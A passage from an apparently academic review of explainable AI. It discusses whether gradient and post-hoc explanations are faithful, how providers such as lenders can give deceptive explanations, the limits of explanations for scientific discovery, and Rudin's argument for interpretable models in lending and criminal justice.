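Their treatment of faithfulness is less convincing. They regard it as a purely technical property that developers can check first, without users. They also count gradient methods as faithful by design, because these methods compute exactly the formula that defines them. But a gradient can be correctly computed as zero even when the feature accounts for the whole output, as on the flat part of the function that rises to 1 and then stays there. Whether that zero is faithful depends on what the reader takes it to mean, which is why Sullivan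 puts purpose first.

An explanation can be distorted without bad intentions, but some people have reason to mislead. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) raised the problem of economic incentives in *Deceptive AI Explanations*. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking Explainable AI* that a dishonest provider could use research on which explanations people find most satisfying to produce explanations that deceive.

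In *When Explanations Deceive*, Tekkesinoglu (2026) attributes unintentional deception to the limits of methods and human error, and intentional deception to fabrication, concealment and manipulation. A grey area lies between them, where someone knows a method's limits and ignores or exploits them. A lender would fall into this area if it knew the applicant failed both conditions but still wrote "income" because that explanation passes a standard test. An auditor who sees only the letter and the test result could not tell whether the lender chose the test in good faith, so records of why it chose its method would be better evidence.

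### From the model to the world

Scientists often explain a model to learn about what it predicts. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation are not enough for this, even if both are perfect. A reliable model predicts outcomes correctly, but it may reach its predictions by a different process from the one that produces the outcomes in nature, and a faithful explanation describes only the model.

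When one feature is a copy of the other, the models $f=x_1$ and $g=x_2$ can both predict a disease perfectly, but their correct explanations name different features. If the disease has a single cause, at least one of these features is not the cause, and both may be mere symptoms. To find out what causes the disease, a scientist has to intervene on the disease itself or use what is already known about it.

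Oh and Jin distinguish claims about how something actually works from claims about how it might work. An explanation of a reliable model cannot by itself establish the first kind. It can suggest the second kind, but they argue that even a serious hypothesis needs outside support, such as prior theory or a way to test it. Their view is closer than it may seem to that of *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), which argues from biomedical cases that explanations can produce new hypotheses if scientists admit the explanations are approximate and test them empirically. Under both views, a researcher could use SHAP to choose the next experiment but would still have to run it.

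*How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) reviews philosophers who think that an explanation always answers a particular question, so no explanation is ideal in every context. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, similarly distinguishes the immediate aim of explaining some aspect of a model from the ultimate aim that the explanation serves. These views support Sullivan's decision to start with purpose, but they do not make every explanation acceptable for some purpose. A heatmap that stays the same when all the model's weights are randomized is a poor answer to any question about what the model learned.

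### Readable models or better-specified explanations

Rudin concludes that people making important decisions should use models they can read. She denies that this usually reduces accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features such as age, income and number of arrests. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted reoffending equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where they came from.

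Simple models also give people fewer chances to make clerical errors. If each of a form's 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of a typing mistake, the chance that the form contains at least one is $1-0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. When a black box comes with a separate explanation, an engineer who finds a problem has two models to check.

Her claim about accuracy dates from 2018 and rests largely on tabular data. She accepts that deep networks brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks developers can make those networks more readable too. For a given task, a developer can test the claim by training a readable model and comparing its accuracy with that of the black box. At least in lending and criminal justice, whoever wants to use the black box should have to justify it, because a wrong explanation can do serious harm and the person affected may have no way to detect the error.

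Even with a readable model, someone must specify what an explanation means. Anyone can read the model of the lender with two conditions, but a letter that gives "income" as the reason still misleads. This lender also faces many of the other problems, including the choice of a reference customer and the difference between what is enough for a refusal and what would reverse it. Readability helps because the lender can publish the rule, and the applicant can then see that a raise alone would not be enough. But with 20 rules and exceptions, the applicant would again need a summary, and somebody would have to decide what to leave out.

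Bove and colleagues would keep separate explanation methods but have developers plan for them from the start. When the model changed, developers would check that the method still suited it. They also propose publishing a factual description of each method's assumptions and limits, like the "model cards" some developers publish. They object to retraining a model so that LIME and SHAP agree about it, because the explanations are supposed to reveal the model.

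Both remedies depend on the cooperation of companies that may prefer secrecy. Rudin notes that a company charging for each prediction could lose its profits if three published rules predicted equally well, and she thinks only policy can solve this problem. Better-specified explanations also need pressure from policy, because a company that profits from a vague explanation has little reason to make it more precise.
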